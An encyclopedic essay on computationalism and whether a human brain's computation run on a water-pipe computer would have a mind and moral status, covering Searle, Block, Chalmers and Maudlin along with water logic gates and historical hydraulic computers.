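# Computationalism and the Moral Status of Minds Running on Water Computers

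## Computationalism, consciousness and moral status

Computationalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that performing the right computation is enough for having a mind, including conscious experience, whatever the machine is made of. A brain performs the computation with nerve cells. If the view is true, a machine that performed it with silicon, or with water running through pipes, would also think and feel. Philosophers have used water as an example for more than forty years, mostly to test the view. The example also raises an ethical question, because if a large enough arrangement of pipes, gates and troughs has a mind, draining it may affect that mind.

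In one hypothetical case, engineers have recorded how each of the roughly hundred billion neurons in a human brain responds to the signals it receives. For every neuron, they have built a small unit of pipes and valves that responds in the same way, using pulses of water instead of electrical ones, and they have connected the units as the neurons are connected. The system covers a great deal of land and runs far more slowly than a brain, but it performs the same computation step for step. It is now repeating the steps the brain went through one afternoon while the person had a toothache and wondered whether to call a dentist. The landowner wants the site back and proposes to drain the system.

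Whether the landowner may go ahead depends partly on whether a toothache is occurring in the plant and whether it belongs to someone who matters morally. It also depends on which acts would wrong that someone. Opening the drains stops the computation, but replacing an iron pipe with a plastic one does not. Nor does topping up the water that leaks away, although over some years this could replace all the water in the plant. Shutting the main valve for the night and reopening it in the morning is harder to classify. So even a person who is convinced that someone is there still has to find out what in the plant that someone depends on.

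### Functionalism and computationalism

Computationalism belongs to functionalism, a broader family of views on which a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simplified account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. In humans, activity in certain nerve fibres may fill this role. If some silicon-based state filled it in a Martian, a functionalist would say that the Martian was in pain too. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical states can fill the same role. The traditional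 rival to functionalism is the identity thesis, on which each type of mental state is a type of neural state. It seems to imply that a creature without a brain like ours could not share our sensations, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation.

Computationalism has roots in Hobbes, who in 1651 described reasoning as a kind of reckoning and compared the heart to a spring, the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels. The version relevant here dates from the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite list of instructions called a machine table. Each instruction has the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it goes into state S2 and produces output O1". On this model, a belief is defined by its place in the table rather than by a fixed behaviour. For example, believing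 that it will rain is a state that leads someone to take an umbrella after looking at the weather report if they are also in the state of wanting to stay dry.

Without some such restriction, functionalists are committed to rather little. As Maudlin observed in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), part of the brain's organisation is chemical. If functionalists may count that chemistry as part of how the brain functions, they are almost certain to find a sufficient condition for consciousness, provided that consciousness has a physical basis at all. They therefore need to choose a level of description below which the details don't matter, and computationalists choose the machine table.

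That level is very abstract, as Maudlin shows with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A valve lifter in a car engine is defined by its function, so it can have many shapes and be made of many materials, but it must transmit enough energy to lift a valve, which a weak photon cannot do. A machine table doesn't require any physical task of that kind, and the requirements it does impose don't rule out a system made of water. The system needs enough distinguishable states to match those in the table, some way of reading and altering its stored symbols, and enough structure that it would have responded correctly had it been in a different state or met a different symbol. This last requirement is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened had things been different.

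Computationalists usually take their terms for what must stay fixed and what may vary from the neuroscientist David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) separates what a system computes from the algorithm it uses, and both from the material that carries out the algorithm. For example, a waiter adding up a bill of 18, 24 and 9 computes the sum, 51. He may add the units column, write down 1, carry 2 and then add the tens, or he may count up from 18 to 42 and then to 51. These are different algorithms for the same sum, and he can carry out either with a pencil and pad, an abacus or the chip in the till. The physical material and parts that carry out the algorithm are the substrate. A theory of mind is substrate-neutral if, on that theory, the substrate makes no difference so long as it carries out the computation.

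Computationalists differ over how much of the algorithm has to match. Few think matching inputs and outputs is enough, because of machines such as the giant lookup table, which Ned Block discussed in 1981. It stores a reply to every possible input and only looks up the right one. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, grants that such a table might reproduce any behaviour without having a mind. The plant does not raise this worry. The engineers copied the brain neuron by neuron, so the plant produces the same outputs as the brain in the same way.

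### The thesis of computational sufficiency

The plant's case depends on a claim that Chalmers also named, now standardly called the thesis of computational sufficiency. According to this thesis, the right computational structure suffices for having a mind and for having many particular mental properties. He wrote the paper in 1993, and it circulated for nearly two decades before a journal published it. He described the thesis then as widely held in cognitive science and quite controversial, and that description is still fair.

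According to computationalism, carrying out the right computation suffices for having a mind. A system that does so has a mind *because* it does so, and needs no special chemistry or living tissue in addition. By contrast, a stomach carries out some computation, as every physical system does, but that computation isn't what makes its activity digestion, since the computer on Chalmers's desk could carry out the same computation without digesting anything.

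Chalmers argues that every system with a mind carries out some computation such that anything else carrying it out would also have a mind, and would share many of the original's specific mental properties. If he is right, and if the engineers copied the brain in enough detail, then the plant has a toothache because the person had one. A weaker claim, that some possible computation is enough for a mind, would be of little use to the landowner, because it could be true even if this plant had no mind.

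He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on a system's surroundings. Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, so a plant in the wrong surroundings may lack much of the person's knowledge and, on some accounts of belief, some of the person's beliefs. Maudlin similarly allows that a molecule-for-molecule replica of his brain that had only just come into existence might be unable to think that ice is made of water, but he supposes that being the replica would feel exactly like being him. The exception doesn't seem to apply to the toothache, because if the toothache depends only on what goes on inside the system, the plant's location and history make no difference to it.

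The thesis leaves open whether a thing could have a mind without computing. Maudlin's version of a computational theory of consciousness adds that some nontrivial computation is necessary, but this does not affect the plant's case, because the plant computes by stipulation. In his version, a system capable of consciousness is actually conscious only while it is running the right program on the right data. A dry plant, or a full one with every valve shut, would therefore be at most capable of consciousness.

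### Consciousness, sentience and intelligence

"Mind" covers several things, and they do not all matter equally to someone deciding whether to drain a water computer. Chalmers divides mental properties into the psychological and the phenomenal. Psychological properties, such as learning, perception and (on his view) belief, are defined by their causal roles, while phenomenal properties consist in how something feels. If learning is just a certain pattern of causes and effects, then a water computer with that pattern learns, and there is little left to argue about. Someone can accept this and still doubt that it feels like anything to be the computer. Most of the dispute over minds in water is about this doubt.

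A system is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is "something it is like" to be that system. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) defines consciousness through examples like the sting of a pinch on the back of the hand, a tune hummed silently, and the memory of being thirsty or dizzy. These share an obvious property that is missing from other mental processes, such as the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from light on the retina. There is no agreed definition of consciousness in terms of measurements, components, or causes and effects. Schwitzgebel thinks shared examples are enough to make clear what the word means, and that the difficulty is finding methods to study consciousness. The rest of the book argues for admitting that nobody knows whether artificial systems could be conscious.

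Sentience is narrower than consciousness: it is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which philosophers call valenced experiences. A toothache feels bad, but looking at a grey wall may feel neither good nor bad. One can at least imagine a creature whose experiences are all neutral in this way, and it would be conscious without being sentient.

Intelligence concerns what a system can do, and the word is used loosely. Schwitzgebel points out that a liberal definition includes even a flywheel, because it responds to its surroundings by storing and releasing energy to smooth out changes in speed, while a strict definition excludes the classic computer programs of the 1960s to 1980s. On either definition, intelligence is a poor guide to feeling. A waterworks that only solved hard equations might count as intelligent, but that alone would be no reason to think that anything in it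 felt pain. On computationalist grounds, the plant has a better claim to feeling pain, because it repeats what a brain did while the brain's owner was in pain.

### Moral status

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that an entity has moral status if it matters morally, at least a little, for its own sake. Such an entity is a moral patient. It need not be a moral agent, which is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for what it does. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

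The plant's mind has moral status only if there is a reason to spare it for its own sake. The plant may belong to the engineers, it took them decades to build, and draining it might flood the neighbours' cellars. These are reasons to leave the plant alone, but they would apply equally to a paper mill, so they don't show that the mind has moral status. Kant gave a similar kind of reason for treating animals well. He thought we should avoid cruelty to them because it might lead us to mistreat people, not for the animals' own sake.

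Utilitarians and many other philosophers disagree about what follows from having moral status. For a utilitarian, it means that a being's pleasures and pains, and whatever else affects its welfare, count in working out which act would do the most good. The landowner would weigh the toothache, and the pleasant afternoons the plant might have later, against the use of the land. For many other philosophers, moral status gives others reasons to act for the being's sake, and these may conflict with the result of any such calculation. Overriding those reasons without justification wrongs the being itself. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry included the possibility of being wronged in its definition of moral status. The current version ties this idea to the non-utilitarian approach and adds that utilitarians could adopt it too. On the non-utilitarian approach,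 it could be wrong to open the drains even if that would do the most good overall.

Philosophers also disagree about what a being must be like to have moral status. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) discusses two main candidates: consciousness, valenced or not, and agency, roughly the capacity to set and pursue one's own goals. Some views require more than consciousness. The proposal that agency is enough without consciousness is more controversial, because many philosophers hold that nothing unconscious can be a moral patient. On nearly any account, a system that has happiness, suffering and its own goals has a strong claim to moral status. A plant that runs a copy of an adult human brain is therefore a convenient test case. If computationalism is true, the plant has all of these features that the person had, so the argument can focus on whether computationalism is true and on what draining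 the plant would do. A plant that ran a mouse's brain, or only the part of a human brain that handles vision, would be a less convenient test case.

### Why water

None of this depends on water in particular, and philosophers have imagined minds in stranger materials. In 1989 Maudlin listed water pipes, toilet paper, windmills and old beer cans among the materials they had imagined. Water is easy to follow because anyone can see whether a trough is full or a stream is running, and there are no hidden electronics onto which a reader might project a mind. It is also easy to interfere with, which makes it useful for asking what kinds of interference a mind would survive.

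Three thought experiments made the water computer the standard example. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a man working the valves of water pipes modelled on a Chinese speaker's brain, to make computationalism look absurd. Maudlin designed a machine with water troughs in place of a computer's memory tape, as part of an argument that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. More recently, philosophers have designed water-driven logic gates that a thin sheet can divide lengthwise into two working gates, so that one computer becomes two with no added water. They ask how many minds there are after the division.

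## How a computer can be made of water

A digital computer works with signals that have two values, 1 and 0, and its logic is the same whatever carries them. A logic gate takes one or more of these signals and produces another according to a fixed rule. Electronic chips use high and low voltages as the two values. In the water-driven gates that philosophers designed to be divided lengthwise, a stream running through a pipe is a 1 and a dry pipe is a 0. A computer also needs to store results and synchronize its parts, and water can do both.

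### Gates

An AND gate gives a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. In the water version, two input pipes point towards each other, and a cup below the gap leads to the output pipe. If both streams are running, they collide and the water drops into the cup. If only one is running, it carries on past the cup and goes down a drain. Two streams bring in twice as much water as one, so a siphon takes off the excess. A 1 then has the same volume everywhere in the machine, and the output of one gate can serve as the input of the next.

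An XOR ("exclusive or") gate gives a 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. It uses the same pipes, but the drain and the output change places. Colliding streams fall into the drain, while a single stream passes over it and lands in the output cup. Both gates have the same shape throughout their depth, which makes the lengthwise division possible.

These two gates can already do a small sum. In binary notation 1 + 1 makes 10, so the XOR gate gives the digit to write down (0) and the AND gate gives the digit to carry (1). But neither gate can produce a stream when both of its inputs are dry, and some computations need that. A NAND ("not and") gate can, because it gives a 1 unless both inputs are 1. To build one, an engineer sends the inputs a and b through an AND gate, then sends the result into an XOR gate whose other input is a stream that never stops:

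NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b))

| a | b | AND(a, b) | XOR(1, AND(a, b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top three rows, no water flows out of the AND gate, so the permanent stream crosses the XOR gate alone and reaches the output. In the bottom row, the permanent stream meets the stream from the AND gate, and both go down the drain.

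NAND gates are enough to build any logical function. If stream a forks and feeds both inputs of a NAND gate, the output is the opposite of a, so the gate works as a NOT gate. The fork halves the flow, so each branch needs topping up from the supply. A NAND gate followed by a NOT gate is an AND gate. With a NOT gate on each input, a NAND gate's output is dry only when a and b are both dry, so it works as an OR gate.

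Any logical function with a finite number of inputs can be written as a table that gives a 1 or a 0 for each combination of inputs. For each row that gives a 1, the engineer builds a chain of AND and NOT gates that runs only for that combination, then joins the chains with OR gates. Take a unit that should send out a pulse when at least two of its three inputs are running. Its table has eight rows, four of which give a 1, so it needs four chains. A unit that copies a neuron with thousands of inputs would need an impractically long table, so an engineer would use circuits that do arithmetic instead. The method still proves that the gates can reproduce the neuron's behavior, provided that a finite table can capture it.

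### Memory, a clock and pumps

Each gate's output depends only on what is flowing into it now. To store a 1 or a 0, the engineer can connect two NAND gates, P and Q, so that the output of each is an input of the other. Each gate also has a control stream, which normally runs. If P's output is running, Q has two running inputs, so Q's output is dry. That gives P a dry input, which keeps P's output running. The reverse, with Q running and P dry, is just as stable, so the pair can hold either value. To switch the running output from P to Q, another part of the machine briefly interrupts Q's control stream. Q starts to run, P now has two running inputs and goes dry, and the pair stays that way after the control stream returns.

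A trough that is full for 1 and empty for 0, as in Maudlin's machine, is a simpler memory than a pair of NAND gates. A float in the trough can work a valve on another pipe, which lets the machine read the value without emptying the trough. The pair of gates holds its value only while water moves through it, so it loses the value if someone turns off the water supply, but a trough that does not leak keeps its value until the water evaporates.

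The gates also need a clock. An AND gate works only if both streams flow at the same time, and a stream that travels through a long pipe may arrive after the other has stopped. The designers suggest releasing water in regular pulses, using either a motorised valve or a Pythagorean cup, which has no moving parts. The cup contains a bent tube that opens near the bottom of the cup at one end and leads out through the base at the other. A tap fills the cup steadily. When the water rises above the bend, the tube becomes a siphon and drains the cup down to the tube's opening. Air then enters the tube, the siphon stops and the cup starts to fill again.

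The cup holds V litres between the mouth of the tube and the top of the bend. The tap supplies q litres a second and the siphon removes Q litres a second, where Q is greater than q. The cup therefore takes V/q seconds to fill and V/(Q − q) seconds to empty. If V is 0.4, q is 0.5 and Q is 2.5, it fills in 0.8 seconds and empties in 0.2, giving one pulse a second.

Finally, water drops a little at every gate, so pumps must lift any result that has to return to an earlier gate. The pumps supply energy but do none of the logic. With gates, memory, a clock and pumps, a water computer can run any program that an electronic computer can run, as long as it has enough memory. A large water computer would often make errors, so it would need error correction like that used in telecommunications. One simple method is to run three copies of a circuit and use the three-input unit above to select the answer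 that at least two of them give.

### A river that only runs downhill

A water computer needs pumps only because it reuses its gates. Another thought experiment describes a conscious river that needs no pumps because it uses each gate only once.

The programmer first rewrites the program so that each instruction runs at most once. A loop that runs a hundred times becomes a hundred copies of the same instructions. Where the original program would have overwritten a stored value, the rewritten program stores the new value in a separate place. No step then depends on a later one, so the builders can lay out the whole program on a mountainside, with each step below the steps it depends on. Water enters at the top and the answer comes out at the bottom. The same water doesn't have to flow all the way down, because each section can keep its own supply and release an amount that depends on how much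 arrives from above.

The programmer also has to handle choices, where the program does one thing or another depending on a result. In the original version of the river, everything after a choice appears twice, once for each branch, so thirty choices in a row lead to about a billion endings. It takes fewer gates to start from the pumped machine and build one complete copy of its gates for every tick of its clock, with each copy feeding the copy below. The number of gates then grows only in proportion to the running time.

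Either way, the builders have to set the maximum number of steps in advance. The computation stops when the water reaches the last gate, finished or not, whereas a pumped machine can continue for as long as someone maintains it. This restricts what the river can compute, but it doesn't obviously rule out a mind. At any fixed clock rate, a human life also takes a finite number of steps, so a long enough river could have enough gates for all of them.

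### Water computers that people have built

Engineers have been computing with water since the 1930s, at first without logic gates. Vladimir Lukyanov built his hydraulic integrator in 1936 to study how temperature caused cracks in the concrete supports of railway bridges (Platonova and Minina, 2018, *Lukyanov's Hydraulic Integrator and Moor's Hydrocal*). The integrator went into series production in 1955, and Soviet engineers used water computers for large models until the 1980s. An American, Arthur Moore, patented a similar device for thermal problems in 1937, but design flaws kept it from wide use.

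In Lukyanov's machine, according to Infobae's *The water computer, a little-known invention that challenged mathematics* (2022), the water levels in a set of chambers stood for numbers, and the flow between the chambers stood for mathematical operations. This suits problems about heat because heat and water can obey the same equation. For a slice of concrete at temperature T, between neighbours at temperatures T₁ and T₂,

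C × dT/dt = (T₁ − T)/R + (T₂ − T)/R

where C is the heat needed to warm the slice by one degree and R is the resistance to heat passing between slices. The equation also describes a water vessel connected to two others by narrow tubes, if T is the water level, C is the area of the vessel's base and R is the resistance of each tube. An engineer could therefore set the starting levels, let the water run and read off how the concrete would cool.

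In 1949, Bill Phillips, a student at the London School of Economics, built the MONIAC, a machine that used water to model a national economy. It stood six and a half feet tall, and the water running through its transparent pipes represented money. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Computer From 1949 Runs on Water*, he wanted students to see the economy at work, which the electronic computers of the time couldn't show because they had no screens. A lecturer could open a valve to cut taxes and watch the level of savings change. Ford and the central bank of Guatemala each bought one.

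The MONIAC and Lukyanov's integrator were analogue computers, in which a water level can stand for any value in a range. Digital logic in fluids came later. By the early 1970s engineers had used jets of fluid to build memory and a simple computer, but the effect they relied on is hard to sustain in very small channels. Prakash, working with Neil Gershenfeld at MIT, avoided this problem by using nitrogen bubbles in water, with a bubble for 1 and no bubble for 0 (*Microfluidic Bubble Logic*, 2007).

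In one of these devices, two input channels meet and then split into a wide channel and a narrow one. A bubble that arrives alone takes the wide channel, which has less resistance. It partly blocks the flow there, so a second bubble arriving at almost the same moment takes the narrow channel. A bubble in the narrow channel therefore means that both inputs were 1 (AND), and a bubble in the wide channel means that at least one was (OR). A signal takes about 2 milliseconds to pass through. For memory, Prakash used a chamber with two lobes, in which a bubble sits in one lobe until an incoming bubble dislodges it.

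Bubbles that arrive at the wrong time cause errors, which become harder to control as circuits grow. In 2015, Katsikis, Cybulski and Prakash solved this with a clock, described in *Synchronous Universal Droplet Logic and Control*. They put magnetic particles into water droplets and set the droplets in oil above a pattern of tiny iron bars. A rotating magnetic field moved every droplet forward one step with each turn. They used this to build NAND and XOR gates, an adding circuit and a one-bit memory. Stanford News' *Just add water* reports that the system could in theory do anything an electronic computer can, though much more slowly. The researchers wanted to control chemical reactions inside the droplets and had no plans to compete with electronic computers.

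None of these machines comes close to being a mind. The MONIAC tracked a few economic totals, and the droplet circuit's memory held a single 1 or 0. But Prakash's chips show that gates, memory and a clock can work in real fluids.

### Size and speed

The size of a water computer that could run a human mind depends on how much computation a brain does, which nobody knows precisely. After consulting more than thirty experts, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. An operation here is a single calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed, and warned against relying heavily on any of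 these numbers. The estimates cover only what is needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, so a computationalist who thinks that experience depends on finer details of the brain's activity would need a higher figure.

Suppose that each operation takes 10⁴ gate steps, where a gate step is one gate working once. This is probably high, since Carlsmith cites designs with about 3,000 transistors for multiplying small numbers and over 20,000 for larger ones, and an electronic NAND gate usually contains four transistors. One second of mental life, at 10¹⁵ operations, then takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁹ gate steps. Suppose also that the computer has 10¹² gates, all working once every second. It performs 10¹² gate steps a second, so it needs 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to produce one second of mental life. An afternoon of four hours would take about 4,600 years.

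The answer changes a great deal with the estimate for the brain:

| Operations in one second of mental life | Time the water computer needs |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | about 28 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | nearly 4 months |
| 10¹⁷ | about 32 years |
| 10²¹ | about 320,000 years |

At 0.1 litres of water per gate, the gates hold 10¹¹ litres, or 0.1 cubic kilometres, enough to fill a square lake ten metres deep and a little over three kilometres on each side. With only about ten gates for each neuron, this computer would have to process the neurons in turn, reusing the same gates. The plant on the landowner's site has a separate unit for every neuron, so it would need more gates but run faster.

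Memory would probably take up more room than the gates. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. If the computer stored just eight bits (1s or 0s) for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would need 8 × 10¹⁴ troughs. If each trough held 0.1 litres and half were full, they would contain about 40 cubic kilometres of water. Troughs the size of a sugar cube, holding one millilitre each, would reduce this to 0.4 cubic kilometres.

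The builders could also make the gates smaller and faster. If all 10¹² gates worked at the speed of Prakash's bubbles, 2 milliseconds a step, one second of mental life would take between five and six hours. The downhill river uses each gate only once, so it would need 10¹⁹ gates for one second of mental life, ten million times as many as the pumped machine.

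## Whether a mind could run on water pipes

Even if engineers can run any program on water, running the right one might not produce a mind. Philosophers first introduced water pipes into the debate to argue that it would not.

### Searle's water pipes

Searle's best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room, is about a man who knows no Chinese. People pass Chinese questions into his room, and he looks up the symbols in an English rulebook, copies out the symbols it prescribes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man follows one and still understands no Chinese. Some critics replied that he had picked the wrong program. They argued that if a machine simulated the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, there would be no reason to say that the speaker understood Chinese and the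 machine didn't.

The water pipes are Searle's answer to this "brain simulator" reply. The man now operates a network of pipes and valves in which each connection stands for a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, he looks up which valves to open and close, and eventually the answer comes out at the far end. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The man and the pipes go through the same formal sequence of steps as the speaker's brain.
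2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. The pipes don't understand Chinese.
4. The man and the pipes together don't understand it either, because he could memorise the network and work all the valves in his imagination. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word.
5. So going through the right formal sequence isn't enough for understanding.

The 1980 paper is about understanding, but Schwitzgebel notes that Searle later made clear that he meant the argument to cover consciousness as well.

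Step 4 is the weak one. Maudlin imagines the man running a program for a toothache. No computationalist would expect the man himself to feel it. Any toothache would belong to a second mind, which depends on what the man does with the symbols, while his own mind depends on what his neurons do. Memorising the network and working the valves in his head would not make the second mind's experiences his. Searle finds the idea of a second mind absurd. He may be right, but he needs a separate argument for that, because the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show it.

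The man also makes the system look much smaller than it is. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so with one valve for each synapse, he would need more than three million years to turn every valve once at one valve a second. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about the original room. He argues that matching a current language model by hand would take tens of thousands of lifetimes, and that intuitions formed on familiar cases may be worthless at that scale.

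The valves in the landowner's plant work one another, so there is no operator who could be asked whether he understands Chinese. Steps 2 and 4 therefore don't apply. That leaves step 3, the unsupported claim that pipes don't understand.

### Block's nation of China

Block's example doesn't depend on an operator's ignorance. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which *The China Brain* excerpts, he imagines that the Chinese government agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one simple rule, such as which button to press when a certain signal arrives. The radios connect the citizens to each other and to an artificial body, which they control together as a brain would. The argument has three premises:

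1. If functionalism is true, any system with a person's functional organisation has that person's mental states.
2. The nation could have a person's functional organisation for an hour.
3. There is reason to doubt that the nation would have any experiences.

So there is reason to doubt functionalism. This is the absent qualia argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. Block claims only that the doubt is prima facie, meaning that it stands until someone gives a reason to set it aside.

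Some functionalists attacked the second premise. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that an adequate model of the mind's complexity would need at least 10³⁰˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ people, and that nobody can picture a crowd of that size well enough to have intuitions about it. Numbers like this arise when the citizens work through a machine table. A table with a separate line for every possible pattern of a hundred million on-off elements would have about that many lines.

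The objection doesn't help much here. If each citizen played the part of one neuron, the nation would need a hundred billion people. That is more people than exist, but the plant has that many water units. Anyone who doubts that the nation has experiences will probably doubt that the plant does too.

### How much the absurdity is worth

Maudlin calls arguments of this kind "the ploy of funny instantiation". Someone points out that peculiar materials could carry out a given computation, then appeals to the feeling that such materials can't be conscious. Maudlin shares the feeling but gives it no weight. He can't understand how pulses of water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but he understands no better how electrochemical pulses in neurons do. For all he knows, pulses of water could produce a conscious state too.

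Block anticipated this answer. He agrees that it is hard to see how a lump of grey tissue could have experiences. But each of us knows that we have experiences and a brain, and this overwhelming evidence outweighs the doubt about brains. We have no such evidence about pipes, so the doubt about them remains.

Block is right that the two cases differ, but the difference doesn't justify his third premise. If looking closely at a mechanism makes people feel that it couldn't be conscious, even when it is the one mechanism they know is conscious, then the feeling is a poor guide to other mechanisms. Block's reply does show that Maudlin gives no reason to believe in water minds, but Maudlin wasn't trying to give one. He rejects the funny-instantiation arguments on the way to his own argument against computationalism. A computationalist who wants to show that water minds are possible, rather than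 only answer Block's objection, needs a positive argument.

### Replacing a brain with water

The best-known argument that a mind could run on water pipes is a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses it to defend a principle of organisational invariance. Under this principle, any system that has the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system, and is in the corresponding state, has exactly the same kind of experience. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. In a brain, the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. Chalmers's example uses silicon chips, but he says the conclusion also covers systems built from water pipes.

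The argument, applied to the plant, begins with the person who had the toothache. Surgeons replace one neuron with a tiny water device. It converts the incoming electrical and chemical signals into pulses of water, computes the neuron's response, and converts that back into the signals the neighbouring neurons normally receive. The rest of the brain carries on as before. The surgeons then replace the neuron next to it. The two devices can now exchange water directly, so the surgeons can remove the converters between them. After a hundred billion replacements, only water devices are left, and the result is in effect the plant.

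Suppose the plant feels nothing. Then the toothache must have disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a water device could end a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back could restore it. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with such a jump, and any particular point for the jump would be arbitrary.

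If the toothache faded, the person would have only a mild twinge at the halfway stage. But they would be functionally the same as before, so they would still complain of a throbbing tooth, think about calling the dentist, and sincerely judge the pain to be terrible. They would be conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything they were feeling. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely. Some blind patients do deny that they are blind, but they have a fault in how they form beliefs that this person doesn't have. Chalmers concludes that the experience didn't fade and that the finished system has it too.

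In 1992, Searle had described a different outcome, in which the patient knows that their experience is shrinking as chips replace their neurons. They want to cry out that they are going blind, but hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere for this horrified thought to occur. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and it would be odd for Searle to attribute the thought to the chips, since he denies that computation alone is enough for thought.

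The fading argument shows at most that the plant feels something. Chalmers has a second argument to show that it feels the same thing as the brain. If the plant felt an itch where the brain felt a toothache, the feeling would have to change as the brain was replaced a tenth at a time. A toothache can't turn into an itch in ten steps that are all too small to notice, so at least one pair of neighbouring stages must feel noticeably different. Those stages differ only in the material of a tenth of the brain. One person could then be given both versions of that tenth, one made of neurons and one of water, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the feeling, perhaps from pain to something halfway to an itch, but the person's thoughts and words would go on exactly as they would have without it. The experience would "dance" back and forth, and the person would notice nothing, even when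 paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He keeps the switched portion small because, if it were half the brain, someone could say that each flip created a new person, who would have no earlier feeling to compare.

Chalmers argues only that experience goes with organisation under the laws of nature, and allows that it is logically possible for it not to. Zuboff, in *What Is a Mind?*, uses a similar case to reach a stronger conclusion. A surgeon replaces the left half of someone's visual cortex, which handles the right side of the visual field, with a gadget that affects the rest of the brain in exactly the same way. If the right side of a page now looked strange, the person would still have to say and think that both sides looked alike. Zuboff calls this absurd, and concludes that the same function logically guarantees the same experience.

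He also argues from evolution. If the look of red depended on some chemical in the visual cortex itself, rather than on the chemical's effects, natural selection could not have kept the chemical in the right places, because selection works only on effects. Colours would then look disordered to us, which they don't.

### What the critics deny

Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person can't be badly wrong about what they are feeling. Schwitzgebel doubts that this holds here. The devices guarantee that the person will go on reporting a toothache whether or not the toothache is still there, so the reports are no evidence that it is. Chalmers concedes part of this, saying there would be no point in carrying out the switching experiment because everyone knows what the subject would say.

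So the premise needs other support. The obvious candidate is that people are usually right about whether they are in pain, but everyone who has been right about this had a brain made entirely of neurons. Someone who thinks that neurons matter can accept this evidence and still doubt that a person whose brain was half water pipes would usually be right about their pain.

Chalmers replies that the molecules in a living brain change all the time without changing what its cells do. If experience depended on the material as well as the organisation, our own experiences might be changing now without our noticing. The critic therefore needs to explain why replacing neurons with water matters when the constant changes inside neurons don't. A critic could answer that a neuron with new molecules is still a neuron, but would then need to explain what it is about neurons that matters.

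A further objection to Zuboff's argument is that even if experience helps to cause behaviour, two systems might produce the same behaviour in the same way without having the same experience. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) compares two computers that perform identical computations, one electronic and one hydraulic. Fluid helps to cause what the hydraulic computer does, even though the electronic one performs the same computations without it. Pain might likewise help to cause behaviour in a brain while something painless played the same role in the plant.

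Other critics deny that the replacement could happen at all. Schwitzgebel reports an argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao that probably only another neuron could respond to its surroundings in all the ways a neuron does. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood chemistry and the glial cells that support neurons also affect the cell, and many changes build up inside it long before they affect its firing.

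The finished plant doesn't face quite the same difficulty, because it has no living neighbours and its units can represent nitric oxide with a water level without releasing any. But the argument depends on the half-replaced brain, which does face it. If the laws of nature rule out mixed brains, then nobody is ever badly wrong about a fading toothache, and a critic can say that the plant feels nothing without accepting any strange consequence. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for systems that happened to allow gradual replacement. He may be right, but that is a weaker reason to accept the principle than the one he started with.

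Speed causes a similar problem. Prakash's bubble gates take about 2 milliseconds a step, so a device whose signals passed through fifty gates in a row would respond a tenth of a second late, and much smaller delays can matter in a brain. Chalmers suggests running the experiment on a slowed-down version of the faster system. One could first replace the neurons with fast electronic devices, then slow the whole system and its surroundings together, and then replace the electronics with water. He admits that the change of speed might itself alter experience. But the fading argument seems to apply there too. If the pain weakened as everything slowed down, a rational person would at some stage be badly wrong about their own pain.

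### Views that require life

Searle argues that the pipes understand nothing because they reproduce the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, meaning whatever properties of brain tissue produce mental states. He later called his position biological naturalism, the view that consciousness is a biological phenomenon, like digestion, and that computation alone doesn't produce it.

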